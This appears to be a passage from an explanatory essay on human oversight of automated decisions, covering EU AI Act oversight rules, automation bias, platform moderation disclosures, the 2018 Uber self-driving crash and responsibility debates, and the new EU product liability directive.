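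One of those abilities, in the wording published by the European Commission, is to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students often followed wrong advice even after being taught about the bias.

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws call for different kinds of human involvement. Lawyers often read Article 22 as asking for a person in the loop. Oversight under Article 14 is closer to being on the loop, but the person must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. A bank might therefore satisfy Article 14 by having an excellent supervisor watch its lending software and occasionally step in, but any loan refusals made without the supervisor's intervention would still be solely automated and need an exception under Article 22.

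Baum and Laux also describe an "anticipatory" form of control, in which people set a system's limits in advance and revise them after seeing how it behaves. This suits decisions that are too fast or too numerous to watch. They leave open whether a given arrangement of this kind would legally count as oversight. The question matters for systems such as an automatic grid controller, which people can control only by setting limits beforehand because it acts too fast for them to intervene.

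The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Credit assessment counts as a stand-alone use, according to the National Law Review. The regulation's stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

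The law treats older systems more leniently. If the bank installs its scoring software in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design afterwards, the high-risk rules don't apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company therefore has some reason to install a system before the deadline and avoid significant changes to its design, even if the system needs improvement.

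### Can a rule require people to do what they can't?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and raises two objections. The first is that people are often unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The second is that the policies can then make matters worse, because a flawed system looks acceptable once a person is in charge of it, and the agency or vendor can blame that person when it fails.

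Experiments on automation bias strongly support the first objection. The second is harder to test, but the loan clerk example shows how it could happen. A bank that would hesitate to let unreliable software refuse customers might feel comfortable if a clerk signs each refusal, even if the clerk catches hardly any errors.

A bank can measure whether a clerk's oversight of its software works. Suppose it secretly adds 50 files in which the software has wrongly recommended a refusal, and the clerk catches 5. The clerk's true detection rate is probably between 3% and 22%, far too low to rely on. The bank should also check how often the clerk overturns correct recommendations.

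| Out of 10,000 applications | Number |
|---|---|
| Software's recommendation is wrong | 500 |
| Clerk corrects it (10%) | 50 |
| Software's recommendation is right | 9,500 |
| Clerk wrongly overturns it (1%) | 95 |

In this invented example, the bank would make fewer mistakes without the clerk. It could give the clerk more time or better information and repeat the test, or stop claiming that the clerk makes the system safe.

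Green would accept much of this. The paper proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it, and should submit their plans to public review. The disagreement is mostly about the questions that a successful test leaves open. For example, a clerk who reliably catches arithmetic errors can't decide whether the bank should use postcodes to judge applicants, because that is a policy decision, which testing the clerk can't settle.

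Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Article 26 describes the overseer's qualifications and the Act provides for fines, so McClune (2026), in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, goes too far in complaining that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. But "effective" will mean little until a standard, a regulator or a court connects it to measured results.

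### Labels on moderation decisions

Online platforms make far more decisions about people than banks do. The EU's Digital Services Act lets them automate these decisions but requires disclosure. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it generally has to give the user a statement of reasons. In that statement, it must disclose whether it used automation to find the content or decide what to do about it. All but the smallest companies also send these statements to a public database, using a form that records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

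This is one of the few places where companies report something close to the share of decisions they automate. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements made by large social media platforms over two months in late 2023. Most of the moderation decisions were automated, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok made more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X.

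X's figure of zero is hard to believe. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci compared 353 million statements from the database's first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found many inconsistencies, and X had the most. These figures are also three years old, so they are weak evidence of how platforms divide the work now.

Even accurate statements would give a misleading figure for the share of decisions that are automated, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. Suppose software screens a million posts, removes 6,000, sends 4,000 to human moderators and leaves the rest alone. The moderators then remove 1,000 of those 4,000.

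| What is counted | Automated | Total | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals, which appear in the database | 6,000 | 7,000 | 86% |
| All decisions to remove or keep a post | 996,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.6% |

A machine can also contribute a lot to a decision that is labelled "not automated". Wagner describes Facebook's moderators in the 2010s as low-paid workers who had a few seconds for each item. An algorithm chose the items they saw, partly by counting complaints, and software then checked their answers for consistency. By the criteria in the clerk's table, many of those decisions were quasi-automated, yet a platform could accurately report that a person had made each of them.

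A platform has to tell users about automation even if a decision was only partly automated, whereas the bank's applicant has a right under the GDPR to an explanation of the logic involved only if the decision was solely automated. If banks had to make a similar disclosure about loans, applicants would at least know which questions to ask.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

People disagree about who should answer for serious harm done by a supervised machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody might be to blame for harm done by machines that learn. People are usually responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. If a machine changes its own behaviour as it operates, its manufacturer may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to stop it in time. Matthias called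 this a responsibility gap. He argued that society would have to give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility don't work for them.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite problem, in which too much blame falls on one person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples was the crash of Air France 447, after which much of the attention went to the pilots' errors. In 2026, 17 years after the crash, a French court convicted Airbus and Air France, which moved the blame towards the companies.

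The two ideas lead to different predictions. If there is a gap, investigators will probably struggle to find anyone whose choices explain the harm. If there is a crumple zone, they will probably find several such people, with the punishment falling on the one nearest the machine.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision.

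The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched back and forth. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the pedestrian was moving into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It sounded a warning and began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking when Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering.

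The car was travelling at about 43 mph. If it brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity, it needs about 27 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 29 metres before braking.

| When braking starts to be possible | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | 108 m | A driver who reacts at once stops with about 50 metres to spare |
| 2.9 seconds before impact | 56 m | A driver who reacts at once just stops |
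| 1.2 seconds before impact | 23 m | Software that brakes fully at once hits at about 16 mph |
| 0.2 seconds before impact | 4 m | The car barely slows |

The car's sensors could detect the pedestrian in the dark more easily than a person could, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

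The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of the victim's family soon after the crash.

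The responsibility gap doesn't fit this case well. The software's behaviour was complicated, but investigators traced it to choices that people at Uber had made, such as the one-second delay and the missing rule for pedestrians outside crossings. Several people could have prevented the death.

Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits better, since the only person convicted was the one closest to the machine, who had no say in how it braked. But the driver was still partly to blame, because watching the road was the whole job and doing it would probably have prevented the collision. Elish's idea explains why the punishment was so one-sided, but it doesn't show that the driver deserved none.

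Psychologists had known for decades that attention lapses when people watch a machine for hours, so a company that relies on someone to do this should also expect lapses. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact was too late for a driver whose attention had drifted. The remote agent who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin could end up in a similar position, depending on what investigators find.

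Wagner blames such outcomes partly on "binary liability", the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault. EU rules on reporting aviation incidents instead call for a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for mistakes in line with their experience and training, but gross negligence is not tolerated. Under that approach, streaming a show at the wheel would probably still deserve a penalty, but it would not have drawn attention away from the company's decisions.

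Matthias's responsibility gap is more plausible for software that learns a strategy nobody wrote down, such as the trading programs that worry the Bank of England. Even then, someone chose to use the program, set its limits and decided how much testing was enough. Courts can judge those policy decisions, although they may find it hard to say how much testing would have been reasonable.

### Liability without fault

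Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. The injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the damage. This partly avoids Matthias's problem, because nobody has to prove that an engineer could have predicted what the machine would do.

It was unclear whether the old rules covered software on its own. A new directive settles this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law.

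| Question | What the new rules provide |
|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, including AI and software that runs in the cloud, but not free open-source software developed outside commercial activity |
| What if the software learns or changes after sale? | Courts take its ability to learn into account, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects from updates under its control |
| What if the maker fails to fix a security flaw? | A missing security update can make the maker liable |
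| What if the evidence is inside the company? | A court can order the company to disclose it |
| What if the system is too complex to explain? | A court can presume a defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right |

The last two rows matter most for automated decisions. A pedestrian's family can't inspect the software of the car that failed to brake, and even an expert may struggle to show which part of a learned model caused the error. Under the new rules, the manufacturer could have to disclose its records, and if it didn't, the court could presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise. In most countries it can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, which leaves a small gap in liability for the most unpredictable machines.

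The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the applicant whose bank wrongly refused the loan can't claim under it. That applicant would have to seek compensation under the GDPR and show that the bank or the credit agency breached it. The case would again depend on how strongly the bank relied on the score and what its clerk did.
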